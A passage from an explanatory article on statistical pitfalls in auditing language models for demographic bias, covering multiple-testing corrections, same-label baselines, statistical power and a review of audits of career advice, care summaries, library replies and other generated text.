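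No such standard exists for the length of a chatbot's answer. The length of a single suggestion would be a reasonable choice, since losing one would leave the user worse off. If that length is 10 words, σ is 40 and ω is 10, an auditor with ten texts per prompt and label would need about 36 prompts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true gap is zero. With one text per prompt and label, the auditor would need about 280 prompts.

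Even a convincing equivalence test covers only the average difference. If a model writes 40 words more for women on half the prompts and 40 words fewer on the other half, the mean difference is zero and the audit could pass even with a very narrow equivalence margin. Nghiem and colleagues call this pattern "symmetric instability" and found signs of it in the sentence of each résumé summary that evaluated the applicant. An auditor can look for it by checking whether the gap varies between prompts by more than the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt would produce.

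## How do false findings arise?

If an auditor runs enough tests, even a perfectly fair model will show some statistically significant gaps between groups. Readers who see only the largest of those gaps cannot tell them from real ones. The career-advice audit by Amiri-Margavi and colleagues is a good case to work through because it includes enough detail for a reader to count the tests and check the numbers.

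### 224 tests of career advice

Amiri-Margavi and colleagues collected one answer from GPT-4 and one from Llama-3.1-70B for each combination of 30 career prompts and eight identities. For each model, they compared every pair of identities on sentiment, hedging, politeness and negative tone, using paired Wilcoxon tests. Eight identities make 28 pairs, so the number of tests is

28 pairs × 4 measures × 2 models = 224

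If identity had no effect, about 11 of these tests would still give a p-value below 0.05 on average. The number could easily be much higher or lower in a particular audit because the tests overlap. Each identity is in seven pairs, so one unusual batch of answers can produce several low p-values.

The paper prints the eight largest effects for sentiment and hedging. Three of them have p-values below 0.05.

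| Model | Measure | Comparison | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Hedging | Older US-born women − younger US-born men | −0.33 | 0.012 |
| GPT-4 | Hedging | Older US-born women − younger immigrant men | −0.37 | 0.033 |
| Llama | Sentiment | Older immigrant women − younger immigrant men | −0.20 | 0.047 |

The paper does not give the total number of significant results. Chance alone would be expected to produce 10, so a total of 40 would suggest that identity had some effect.

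The authors say they did not correct the p-values, and they call the results "hypothesis-generating". Their abstract is less cautious and describes the disparities as "systematic". The conclusion also cites an effect size of "up to 0.46" beside the p-value of 0.047, although the 0.46 comes from a different comparison, whose p-value was 0.070.

### Correcting for the number of tests

Suppose an audit runs five tests and gets the p-values below. Without a correction, four of them count as significant. The other columns show the threshold for each p-value under three common corrections.

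| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.0250 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| **Significant results** | **1** | **2** | **3** |

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false finding at or below 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is less strict. It goes through the p-values from lowest to highest, compares each with 0.05 divided by the number of tests still left, and stops at the first one that fails.

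The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false findings but limits their share. It compares the *k*-th lowest of *m* p-values with 0.05*k*/*m*, finds the highest p-value that does not exceed its threshold, and accepts that result and every result with a lower p-value. On average, no more than 5% of the findings are false, provided that the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. This method suits an audit that screens many measures for further study, while Bonferroni or Holm suits one in which a single false finding of bias would be harmful.

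For 224 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.0002, far below the lowest p-value in the published tables, 0.012. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, a p-value of 0.012 would pass only if at least 54 of the 224 results were that low.

An auditor also has to decide which tests belong to the same family, the set of tests that a correction covers. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) corrects yes-or-no measures separately from continuous ones, and puts unrelated attributes in separate families. Abeliuk and colleagues recommend a hierarchical correction for future audits like theirs. This method typically tests whole groups of hypotheses first, then tests individual hypotheses only in the groups that pass. Smaller families have less strict thresholds, so the auditor should define them before seeing any results. For the career advice, the choice of family doesn't change the published results.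 Even if GPT-4's 28 hedging comparisons formed their own family, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0018.

Large, consistent differences mostly survive correction for multiple testing. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) told four small models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to pretend to be people of a given age, race and gender and to rate their feelings about news headlines. Of 368 regression coefficients, 281 had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about 18. After Benjamini–Hochberg correction 276 were still significant, and after Holm correction 222 were. In 82 of the 84 significant comparisons between Black and White personas, the models gave the Black persona more negative feelings, a more lopsided split than chance would produce.

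*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) compared how models scored on a knowledge test when they played different personas. Only 5 of the 720 comparisons were significant, and 2 remained significant after a Bonferroni correction.

### One extra hedging word in three answers

A gap can be misinterpreted if its units are misreported. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues define hedging as the number of words and phrases such as "might" and "it depends" per 100 words of text, but their published averages do not fit that definition. All 16 averages for hedging, and all 16 for politeness, are a whole number divided by 30 and rounded. For example, 0.40 is 12/30 and 0.73 is 22/30. Only 30 of the 100 two-decimal numbers from 0.00 to 0.99 have this property, so 32 in a row cannot plausibly be a coincidence. Raw counts averaged over 30 answers would always have this property, but rates would not, because the answers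 differ in length.

The tables therefore probably show raw counts. If so, GPT-4 used 12 hedging words in its 30 answers to older US-born women, 22 in its answers to younger US-born men and 23 in its answers to younger immigrant men. The two significant gaps are 10 and 11 words in roughly 4,500 words of advice, or about one extra hedging word, such as "might" or "could", for every three answers.

The effect size implies that GPT-4 hedged more often for one user than the other on at most 16 of the 30 prompts. A mean gap of 0.33 and a *d* of 0.50 imply a standard deviation of 0.67, so the squared differences for the 30 prompts add up to about 16. Every prompt with a difference adds at least 1 to that sum.

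### Why an interval and a p-value can disagree

Llama's largest sentiment gap, between older immigrant women and younger US-born men, has a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.070 although its bootstrap interval excludes zero, probably because a few prompts had very large differences.

Suppose answers to the older women scored 1.2 lower on six of the 30 prompts, and the other 24 differences were tiny and evenly split between positive and negative. The mean gap would be −0.24, as in the study, with a *d* of about −0.49 and a bootstrap interval of roughly −0.42 to −0.08, but the Wilcoxon test would give a p-value of about 0.09. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size, so it gives a drop of 1.2 only slightly more weight than the next smaller difference, however small that is, whereas the mean counts the full 1.2.

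VADER can easily produce such drops, because several negative words in one answer can pull its score from near 1 to below zero. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues report no extreme outliers, so the real pattern may be less lopsided than this example. Reading the lowest-scoring answers would show whether they were colder or just contained words like "risk".

### Comparing a label with itself

An auditor can see how large a gap chance can produce by comparing two batches of text generated with the same identity label. Because the label is the same, any gap between the batches is a false finding.

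In *FairPair*, Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick (2024) built this same-label baseline into their measure of bias. They had six models, from GPT-2 to InstructGPT, continue sentences about John at work, such as "John is a man, working as a doctor", and the same sentences about Jane. They then had GPT-3.5 change John to Jane in the texts about John, so the name itself could not affect the score.

For each prompt, they calculated the average difference in VADER score between a text written for John and one written for Jane, *B*. They also calculated the average difference between two texts written for the same person, *V*. Their measure compares the two:

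*F* = *B*² / (*V*(John) × *V*(Jane))

A value near 1 means that texts written for different people differ about as much as texts written for the same person.

| Model | Two texts for John | Two texts for Jane | One of each | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.229 | 0.243 | 0.239 | 1.03 |
| GPT-J | 0.204 | 0.213 | 0.208 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.190 | 0.194 | 0.193 | 1.01 |
| InstructGPT | 0.163 | 0.208 | 0.192 | 1.09 |

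Sampling noise can look like substantial bias. For InstructGPT, a text for John and a text for Jane differed by 0.192 on average, but two texts for Jane differed by even more, 0.208. Nearly all of the raw difference was therefore sampling noise, although InstructGPT's *F* of 1.09 was the highest of the six. Some of the excess over 1 arises because the texts for Jane varied more than those for John. If the scores followed bell curves with equal means, this difference in spread alone would give an *F* of 1.03.

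A low *F* does not rule out bias in content. *F* computed on words instead of sentiment was at most 1.04, yet the continuations for John more often mentioned finance and technology, and those for Jane more often mentioned family and hobbies. The method also needs many texts, because the estimates of *B* settled only after roughly 100 to 300 samples.

Amiri-Margavi and colleagues generated one answer per prompt and identity, so their data contain no such baseline. Someone could add one by sending each model the 30 prompts eight times with the same identity, treating the eight batches as separate groups, and running the same 112 tests per model. This would take 240 requests per model, as many as the original audit. It would show how many significant results the procedure produces, and how large the largest gap tends to be, when the groups differ only by chance.

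A same-label baseline measures only sampling randomness, not the variation between names from the same group. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked for that variation in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They had five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, judge applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care that differed only in the applicant's name. In a placebo condition, they split names from a single race and gender into made-up groups and compared those groups.

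Harmless rewording provides a third baseline. *Compared to What?* found that on 919 medical cases, paraphrasing changed models' answers about as often as the targeted changes did. A count of changed answers would therefore be poor evidence of bias in those cases.

### Choosing what to report

Reporting only the largest gaps makes chance look like a pattern. Suppose Llama's answers to all eight identities had the same true average sentiment. The measured averages would still differ a little, so an auditor who compared the highest and lowest would always find a gap. Given the spread of the published differences (a standard deviation of about 0.52), that gap would average 0.19 and would exceed 0.29 about one time in twenty. The actual gap between Llama's highest and lowest groups was 0.24, which looks unusual as a single comparison but is not unusual for the largest of 28 pairwise gaps.

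Choosing a measure after seeing the results has a similar effect. With four independent measures and no real difference, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. With seven measures it is 30%. If an auditor tries seven and reports only one, readers can't correct for the other six. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues guarded against one version of this problem by fixing their word lists in advance.

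A stronger safeguard is to publish the whole analysis plan before collecting the data. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) did this in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, which measured how similar GPT-3.5's texts about each group were to one another. They also reported six alternative measures of similarity, labelled as additions to the plan. In pilot tests, 10 or even 100 texts per prompt gave unstable estimates, so they collected 500.

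A plan does not prevent design mistakes, as Vohra and Ravikiran found in their own work. When they reworded the instructions for rating job applicants, applicants with Black names averaged 3.01 out of 5 and those with White names 3.43, an apparent penalty that had not appeared with the original wording. But an error in assigning names had given the Black names weaker applications. After they distributed the applications evenly, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for White names.

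### Temperature, prompts and model versions

A finding can also be true only for the settings that produced it. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) tested how much the settings affected results for GPT-2 and GPT-3. They used openings from BOLD and short templates such as "The woman is the most", and divided the average score for women by the average for men. Detoxify and Perspective are programs that score toxicity. These are the ratios for GPT-3 at a temperature of 1.0, with ten new tokens per text.

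| Openings | VADER sentiment | Regard | Toxicity (Detoxify) | Toxicity (Perspective) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 1.25 | 1.03 | 1.83 | 0.85 |
| Templates | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.22 | 1.30 |

With BOLD's openings, one program rated the texts about women much more toxic than those about men, and the other rated them less toxic. VADER scored the texts about women as more positive than those about men with one set of openings, and as slightly less positive with the other.

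Decoding settings and the number of texts counted also changed the results. For GPT-2 texts of ten tokens, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 reversed which gender got the more toxic text. Lengthening BOLD's continuations from 10 to 50 tokens raised the toxicity ratio from 1.07 to 1.43. The ratio for Hispanic and Latino Americans compared with European Americans fell from 1.32 to 1.05 when the researchers counted the ten most toxic of 20 continuations per prompt instead of only the most toxic one.

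Some of these swings may be noise, because the paper gives no confidence intervals and the GPT-3 results are based on five texts per prompt. Ratios also exaggerate small gaps when both averages are close to zero, as VADER averages can be. The paper's comparison of VADER with a DistilBERT classifier is unreliable because the version it links to was trained to answer questions, not to judge sentiment.

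Newer models still respond to wording, though less strongly. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes. At temperature zero, answers differed across three equivalent wordings in 10.5% of cases, compared with 6.3% across three identical requests. More than half of the apparent effect of wording could therefore have been ordinary inconsistency.

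Gan and colleagues also show how to reduce the problem without collecting more responses. They compared ways to estimate a model's average over 360 prompt templates from 200 responses. Using one template for all 200 gave an average error of 10.6 percentage points. Drawing the 200 at random from all combinations of template and stereotype cut the error to 1.9 points.

Some conclusions hold when the wording changes. In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini's bias score in English ranged from 0.26 to 0.48 across three wordings, but every model's score stayed positive under all three. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reworded its questions about people in different places for GPT-6 Luna and one other model, and the main patterns remained.

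Evidence is mixed on how much temperature affects bias scores. *DIF* (2025) found that changing temperature added substantial noise to the scores, with no clear pattern across models. In *FAIRGAMER* (2025), raising it from 0 to 1 improved one fairness score for DeepSeek-V3.2 by at most about 5%. Both studies scored choices and ratings, so they cannot show how much the length or sentiment of a long answer would change.

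The form of the question can matter more than its wording. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) found much stronger preferences when models had to choose between two people ("Mary or James?") than when they judged each separately. Vohra and Ravikiran found no reversal when they let models rank applicants as equal. An auditor may therefore get a different result by asking a model which of two texts sounds warmer than by having it score each text alone.

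Results can also differ between model versions, just as two models in the Chilean study favoured opposite social classes. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2026 résumé-screening study by Gao and colleagues in which the direction of racial bias reversed between older and newer models. Even a correct result for GPT-4's January 2024 version is therefore weak evidence about a model released in 2026.

### Missing a real difference

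Small audits also miss real gaps. With 30 prompts, a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if *d* is at least about 0.5, as Amiri-Margavi and colleagues acknowledge. If the true effect is 0.2, the chance is about 20%. The estimate would have to reach about 0.37 to be significant, so an audit that detected the effect would report it as nearly twice its real size or more.

Low power makes the significant results less trustworthy too. Suppose there is a real gap, with a *d* of 0.2, in 24 of 224 tests and no gap in the other 200. The audit would detect about five of the real gaps and report about ten false ones, so about two-thirds of its findings would be wrong.

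Correcting for multiple tests reduces false findings but makes real differences harder to detect. With 30 prompts and a Bonferroni correction for 224 tests, the effect size (*d*) would have to be about 0.9 for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To have the same chance of detecting a *d* of 0.3, a study would need about 90 prompts for a single test and about 235 with the correction.

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, and none survived a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, though one was borderline. Loan ratings favoured Black applicants by 0.045 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval of 0.016 to 0.074. That interval implies a p-value of about 0.003, which would have passed if they had corrected only the 12 comparisons of ratings. Whether this tiny gap counts as significant therefore depends on which comparisons are corrected together. They report their small rating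 gap in hiring as "below the correction threshold", not as zero, which is the right way to describe such a result.

They also tested whether their analysis could detect a known gap by planting artificial gaps in the rankings of medical cases. The analysis estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller gap included zero, so the analysis could not reliably detect gaps that small. An auditor of text could run the same test by adding ten words to every answer for one group and checking that the analysis detects the difference.

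Running fewer tests on the same data is often better than correcting for many. The eight identities in the career-advice audit combine age, gender and nationality. Comparing all the older users with all the younger ones, and likewise for gender and nationality, would take 24 tests instead of 224, and each would use all 240 of a model's answers. If the published averages are raw counts, GPT-4 averaged 81 hedging words for younger users and 57 for older ones, while Llama averaged 38 and 37.

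GPT-4's age gap is more interesting than any single pair, but it is not yet a finding. Treating each hedging word as an independent event gives a p-value of about 0.05, and the test was chosen after the pattern was visible in the data. A follow-up audit with new prompts could test that one difference alone, without correcting for multiple comparisons.

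## What have audits of health, care, library and messaging tasks found?

Some audits of practical writing tasks found that models write much the same for everyone, while others found clear gaps between demographic groups. In one case, two models of similar size gave opposite results on the same records. The findings of no difference also vary in strength. One is based on thousands of matched texts, while another comes from an audit that would probably have missed a modest gap.

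### Discharge instructions for 100 patients

Hanna, Wakene and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*, had four models write discharge instructions using data from 100 hospital encounters of patients with HIV. Discharge instructions are the advice patients take home from hospital. Race was one entry in a table, next to the diagnosis and how well the disease was controlled. Each model received every encounter four times, with the patient listed as African American, Asian, Hispanic White or non-Hispanic White, and so wrote 400 texts.

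The researchers scored sentiment and subjectivity with TextBlob and readability with the two Flesch formulas. They also counted each type of named entity, such as people, places and organisations. The table gives the p-value for each comparison of the four groups.

| Measure | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Subjectivity | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
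| Reading ease | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Reading grade | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Named entities | 0.55 | 0.047 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

They also compared how often the 10 and the 50 most common words appeared, and found no significant differences. Of the 28 tests they ran, one or two would be expected to have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Only the test of GPT-4's entity counts did, and no pair of groups differed significantly after a Bonferroni correction. The article lists text length among its measures, but its results section reports no test of it.

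With 100 texts per group, this design had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if one group's average differed from the others by at least about 0.4 standard deviations. If reading grades had a standard deviation of 1.5, that difference would be 0.6 of a school grade. The audit could therefore have detected a gap as large as the two grades Kondrup and Imouza reported for intersex patients, but would usually have missed a gap of a quarter of a grade.

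Hanna and colleagues could have detected smaller gaps with the same texts. They used tests for independent groups, although all four groups had the same 100 encounters. If texts about the same patient had a correlation of 0.5, a test that matched texts by patient could have detected a gap of 0.27 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8, it could have detected a gap of 0.17.

The word counts suggest that the texts were very similar. For the 50 most common words, the chi-squared statistic would average 147 if each group's words were independent draws from the same vocabulary. The four models' values were between 84 and 93, so the groups' counts matched more closely than independent draws would. The shared patients probably explain part of this, and the prompt's required output structure may explain the rest.

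Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed real differences and call the models only "relatively invariant" to race. Their results rule out large differences in tone and readability for this task but do not show that the texts were equivalent.

### Summaries of care records

A larger audit, Rickman's (2025) *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, found that the result depended on the model. It started with descriptions of older people's needs that social workers in London had written. Llama 3 corrected each description and wrote a copy with the gender changed, so "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman kept the 617 pairs whose sentences matched in number and length. Four models summarised both versions under six length settings, so each model produced 3,702 summaries per gender.

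Rickman first ran three sentiment scorers on the original pairs, which differed only in gender. One, based on DistilBERT, scored the men's and women's versions differently, so Rickman dropped it. The other two were a regard classifier and SiEBERT, which labels each sentence positive or negative. In the table, a gap above zero means the summaries of women scored higher. The last column counts the words a model used significantly more often for one gender.

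| Model | Regard gap | p-value | SiEBERT gap | p-value | Words that differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (2019) | −0.004 | 0.051 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 21 |
| T5 (2019) | −0.005 | 0.007 | −0.010 | 0.019 | 2 |
| Gemma 7B (2024) | 0.007 | < 0.001 | 0.042 | < 0.001 | 34 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | −0.002 | 0.25 | −0.006 | 0.20 | 0 |

Gemma's SiEBERT gap means that roughly four more sentences in every hundred were positive in summaries about women. The gap is fairly secure, even though the six summaries of each record are not independent. In the worst case, six summaries would carry no more information than one, so the standard errors should be √6 (about 2.4) times larger. The *t*-value for Gemma's SiEBERT gap would then fall from 9.7 to 4.0, which is still significant. The regard gap would no longer be significant, because its *t*-value would fall from 3.8 to 1.6.

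Gemma's summaries of women had a more positive tone but left out more health problems, so an auditor who measured only sentiment might have wrongly concluded that it favoured women. Terms for physical health appeared 15,065 times in its summaries of men and 14,391 times in those of women. Terms for mental health appeared 3,623 and 3,351 times. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found just 18 invented diagnoses across all four models, so the difference comes from omission. Since councils allocate care according to need, a woman whose summary leaves out her illnesses could receive less care.

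Some of the word differences are less serious. Gemma often opened women's summaries with a phrase like "The text describes", so "text" appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. This opening may have contributed to the omissions, because it used up part of the 50 or 75 tokens to which some summaries were limited. Comparing only the summaries without a limit would show whether it did. Gemma also used "unable" more often for men (373 times against 276), which Rickman interprets as blunter language about disability. But it used "able" more often for men too (848 against 689), so part of the difference may come from describing men directly instead of describing the text.

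The result for Llama 3 is much better evidence of equal treatment than the results for discharge instructions. The 95% interval for its SiEBERT gap is about −0.014 to 0.003, which excludes a gap close to Gemma's. The interval may be somewhat too narrow, because the regression assumed that gender had the same effect in every record. Llama 3 also made the gender swaps in the texts it later summarised, so it was working with its own phrasing. Repeating the audit with swaps made by another program would show whether this affected the result.

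### Answers to library emails

A 2006 audit found that human librarians gave less complete and less courteous replies to emails signed with African American or Arab-sounding names. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (Wang, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites that result as a reason to test models in the same role. The test emails asked for articles on a special collection, the origin of a sports team's name, or a city's population in two different years. The signature signalled the sender's sex and race, and a line below it stated the sender's role, such as "Undergraduate student". Five models wrote 2,500 answers each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 1,976.

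The researchers trained classifiers to guess the sender's group from the words in the answer, after masking titles such as "Ms." If the answers don't depend on the group, the classifiers should do no better than chance. The table shows the accuracy of the simplest classifier, a logistic regression. The researchers did not compare length or sentiment between groups.

| Model | Race or ethnicity (chance 16.7%) | Sex (chance 50%) | Role (chance 16.7%) |
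|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.6% | 55.0% | 26.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 18.0% | 51.4% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.4% | 50.3% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4o | 16.4% | 50.0% | 29.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.1% | 49.6% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.9% | 50.9% | 34.3% |

Only Llama's answers differed enough for a classifier to predict the sender's sex better than chance, and the word "dear" accounted for the difference. It appeared in 66.2% of answers to women and 48.4% of answers to men. This does not make the answers less helpful. Guessing "woman" whenever an answer contained "dear", and "man" otherwise, would be right 59% of the time, compared with 55% for the classifier. A classifier can therefore perform near chance even when there is a real difference in the use of one word.

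Wang and colleagues also exaggerate the difference when they say that "dear" makes a female recipient about 2,700 times more likely. Going by the percentages, it only doubles the odds. The larger number comes from a regression coefficient for a full unit of weighted word frequency, which is far more than one greeting would normally add.

The evidence on race is weak. Llama's 18.6% is the only result the study marks as significant, but its confidence interval implies a p-value of about 0.006, above the study's threshold of 0.0028. The names also revealed little about race, so the models may not have recognised the groups. The researchers chose first names by sex alone, and a surname could represent a group even if few people with that surname belonged to it. For example, a sender labelled White could be called John Wang, because 2.6% of people named Wang in the census data are White. Still,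 the conclusion that names made little difference agrees with OpenAI's name study.

All six models' answers varied with the sender's role. Answers to academic staff and outside users were more likely to contain the word "research" than answers to undergraduates. Compared with undergraduates, GPT-4o used "dear" more often for graduate students and less often for outside users. However, the emails stated the role outright but signalled sex and race only through a name, so the study can't show that models adapt more to a person's role than to their sex. That comparison would require emails that state role and sex in the same way.

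### Messages written for a target group

Unlike those three audits, Islam's audit from January 2026 asked models to write differently for different groups. The prompt requested a 50-word message encouraging people of a stated age group, gender and US region to support clean energy or fossil fuels. Writing the same message for everyone would have ignored part of the request, so a significant difference is unsurprising. It is more useful to ask whether the changes rely on stereotypes.

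Islam scored the messages' formality with a trained classifier, and all three models wrote least formally to people aged 18 to 24. Age accounts for 27% of the variation in formality for Llama 3.3, 12% for GPT-4o and 8% for Mistral Large 2.1, calculated from the published *F* values. Llama wrote less formally to people over 65 than to those aged 25 to 44, so formality did not always rise with age. The sizes of Llama's age gaps need checking, because two of the six differences in the published table are inconsistent with the other four.

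Gender mattered less, and only one of the three models, Llama, showed a significant difference. It wrote more formally to women than to men (p = 0.001, effect size about 0.3). Forms of address may explain part of this gap, because Llama's most distinctive nouns for men included "guy", "dude" and "bro", while those for women included "lady" and "woman". Masking these words before scoring would show how much of the gap remains.

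The results for emotion are less reliable. Islam's gender comparison covered two themes and used a classifier that gives each message a probability for 27 emotions and a neutral category. With three models, that makes 168 possible tests, each comparing 20 messages for men with 20 for women. The published table has 25 results with p-values below 0.05, but chance alone would produce about eight. The paper reports no correction for the number of tests. A Benjamini–Hochberg correction across all 168 would leave five significant results, all from Llama.

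Four of those five concern sadness, grief or nervousness, to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.2% or less for both genders. The larger differences would not remain significant after correction for the number of tests. For example, Llama's messages about future generations had an average probability of 31% for "caring" when written to women and 15% when written to men. This difference might be real, but 20 messages per gender are too few to confirm it among so many tests.

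The most consistent difference between messages to men and messages to women was in certainty. For each message, Islam counted words that express certainty, such as "will" and "must", and hedges such as "might", then divided the difference between the two counts by their sum. For all three models, messages to men had higher scores, with p-values of 0.0003, 0.0025 and 0.0035. These results would survive a Bonferroni correction for all 12 gender tests of persuasive language. But the list of hedges includes "can", so a confident slogan like "Together, we can power our homes" counts as hesitant. The messages would have to be rescored to tell whether the models' messages to women sounded less sure or just used more slogans of this kind.

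The audit also needs a baseline for how much naming any audience changes a message. An auditor could ask for messages to "people" in general and to an arbitrary group, such as left-handed people. If the two sets differed, some of the differences between messages for different genders might come simply from naming an audience.

### Disability and age in newer studies

Three studies from November 2026 cover disability, age and eating disorders, and include some newer models. Only the disability study reports a readability score.

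In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked five open models, including GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1, 500 advanced questions from ten fields. They compared the answers to each plain question with the answers to 26 versions that disclosed a disability, for a total of 65,000 pairs. Ten versions began with a sentence such as "I am deaf and rely on captions", and sixteen followed an earlier exchange about something like screen-reader settings.

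Disclosure lowered the average reading grade from 12.7 to 11.8, a drop of 0.86 grades before rounding. Resampling whole questions produced a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.21 for the drop.

The reading grade is stronger evidence than the study's main index, which estimates how much technical content an answer loses compared with the answer to the plain question. The index averaged 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval that excludes zero. But it counts only losses, not gains, so part of the 0.34 is noise that would also appear between two answers to the same plain question.

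The drop in reading grade could also have causes other than disability. A model may answer more conversationally after any earlier exchange, whether it was about screen-reader settings or a printer. In some of the earlier exchanges, users also asked for help that would justify simpler language, such as literal instructions for an assignment. A comparison with a neutral earlier exchange of the same length would separate the effect of disclosing a disability from the effect of having an earlier conversation.

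Readability scores did not reflect the change that worried the researchers most. Physics answers lost the most mathematical notation but had one of the smallest drops in reading grade. In one selected example, a blind user asked a screen-reader question and then asked for a derivation of the Black–Scholes equation for pricing options. The answer gave an analogy to insurance instead of the derivation. In 300 comparisons, people with relevant backgrounds chose the answer without disclosure 82% of the time. Upadhyay and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, but only on prompts that had produced large differences in the open models, so those results cannot show how common the problem is.

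*Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examined age bias in 594 stories from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt asked for a 500-word story on one of 22 everyday topics "for an older adult", "for a younger adult" or "for a person". When the prompt gave no age, the median age of the main character was 30. Younger people helped the main character in about 55% of the stories for older adults. Older characters solved the central problem themselves in 46% of stories and younger ones in 57%, but this difference was not significant.

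The wording mixes two kinds of audit, because a story "for an older adult" could be about an older person or for one to read. The study did not compare length or sentiment. A sentiment score could miss the bias in the study's title, which comes from one of Llama's stories. "Eager" is a positive word, but "despite her age" implies that ambition is surprising in an older woman.

The third study, *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), deals with health advice. The researchers put 97 questions from an eating-disorder forum to GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B, adding short biographies of the user, and Claude graded the answers for safety. Body size made the largest difference, ahead of race and gender. Surface measures could not replace this grading, because safe and unsafe diet advice can have the same length, reading grade and tone.

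### Why the results differ

Most published audits report some bias. In the review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, 15 of 16 studies of gender reported it. That proportion is little evidence of how serious the gaps are, and an audit that runs many tests will often find a gap by chance. Comparing the audits' designs is more informative than counting how many found bias.

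| Audit | Task | How the prompt gave identity | Texts per model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues | Discharge instructions | Entry in a data table | 400 | No gap after correction |
| Rickman | Care summaries | Titles and pronouns in the record | 7,404 | Clear gap for Gemma, none for Llama 3 |
| Wang and colleagues | Library emails | Name for sex and race, label for role | 1,976–2,500 | Role in all six models, sex in one |
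| Islam | Persuasive messages | Stated audience | 440 | Age in all three models, gender less consistent |
| Upadhyay and colleagues | Expert questions | User's disclosure | 13,000 pairs | Reading grade 0.86 lower |
| Sojib and colleagues | Stories | Stated in the request | 198 | Older characters often helped by younger ones |

The care-record audit gives the clearest evidence that the choice of model matters, because all four models summarised the same records. The library audit also supports this, since it detected different treatment of men and women in only one of its six models.

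The task also matters, though no audit in the table varied only the task. The clearest age differences in style came from prompts that asked for tailored messages. Summaries let the model decide what to include, which allowed Gemma to omit illnesses. Discharge instructions with a fixed structure leave less room for the text to differ between groups, and limits of 50 or 500 words nearly rule out finding a difference in length.

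Stating a demographic attribute explicitly does not always produce a difference between groups. The discharge prompts stated race outright and produced no reliable difference, whereas "Mr" and "Mrs" were enough to change Gemma's summaries. The two audits used different models, tasks and attributes, so comparing them can't show how much the type of cue contributed. Testing both kinds of cue on the same records would help measure that.

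Sample size alone could explain this contrast. Gemma's SiEBERT gap was at most about 0.23 standard deviations. The audit of discharge instructions would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference that large between one racial group and the others.

Correcting for multiple tests removes some of the weaker findings, including GPT-4's difference in entity counts and most of the gender differences in emotion. Llama's age difference in formality has a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻²⁹, so it would remain significant under any correction in use. The prompt also came closer to requesting that difference than any of the others.

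## When is a measured difference unfair?

An audit can show that a model gives one group shorter, plainer or warmer answers than another without showing that anyone got a worse answer. Researchers disagree about how much more evidence is needed to call the difference unfair. Some treat any systematic difference as suspect if the user's identity is irrelevant to the request. Others hold that a good answer fits the person who asked, so answers may differ as long as they are equally useful.

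### Parity and adaptation

The parity criterion of Huang and colleagues expresses the stricter view. Its defenders can point out that a user who never asked for a simpler answer cannot see what other people received, and so cannot object. Eloundou and colleagues argue that biases linked to names could reinforce stereotypes in the aggregate even if no single user notices them. Parity is also easier to apply, because the auditor does not have to decide whether 150 warm words are better than 200 cool ones.

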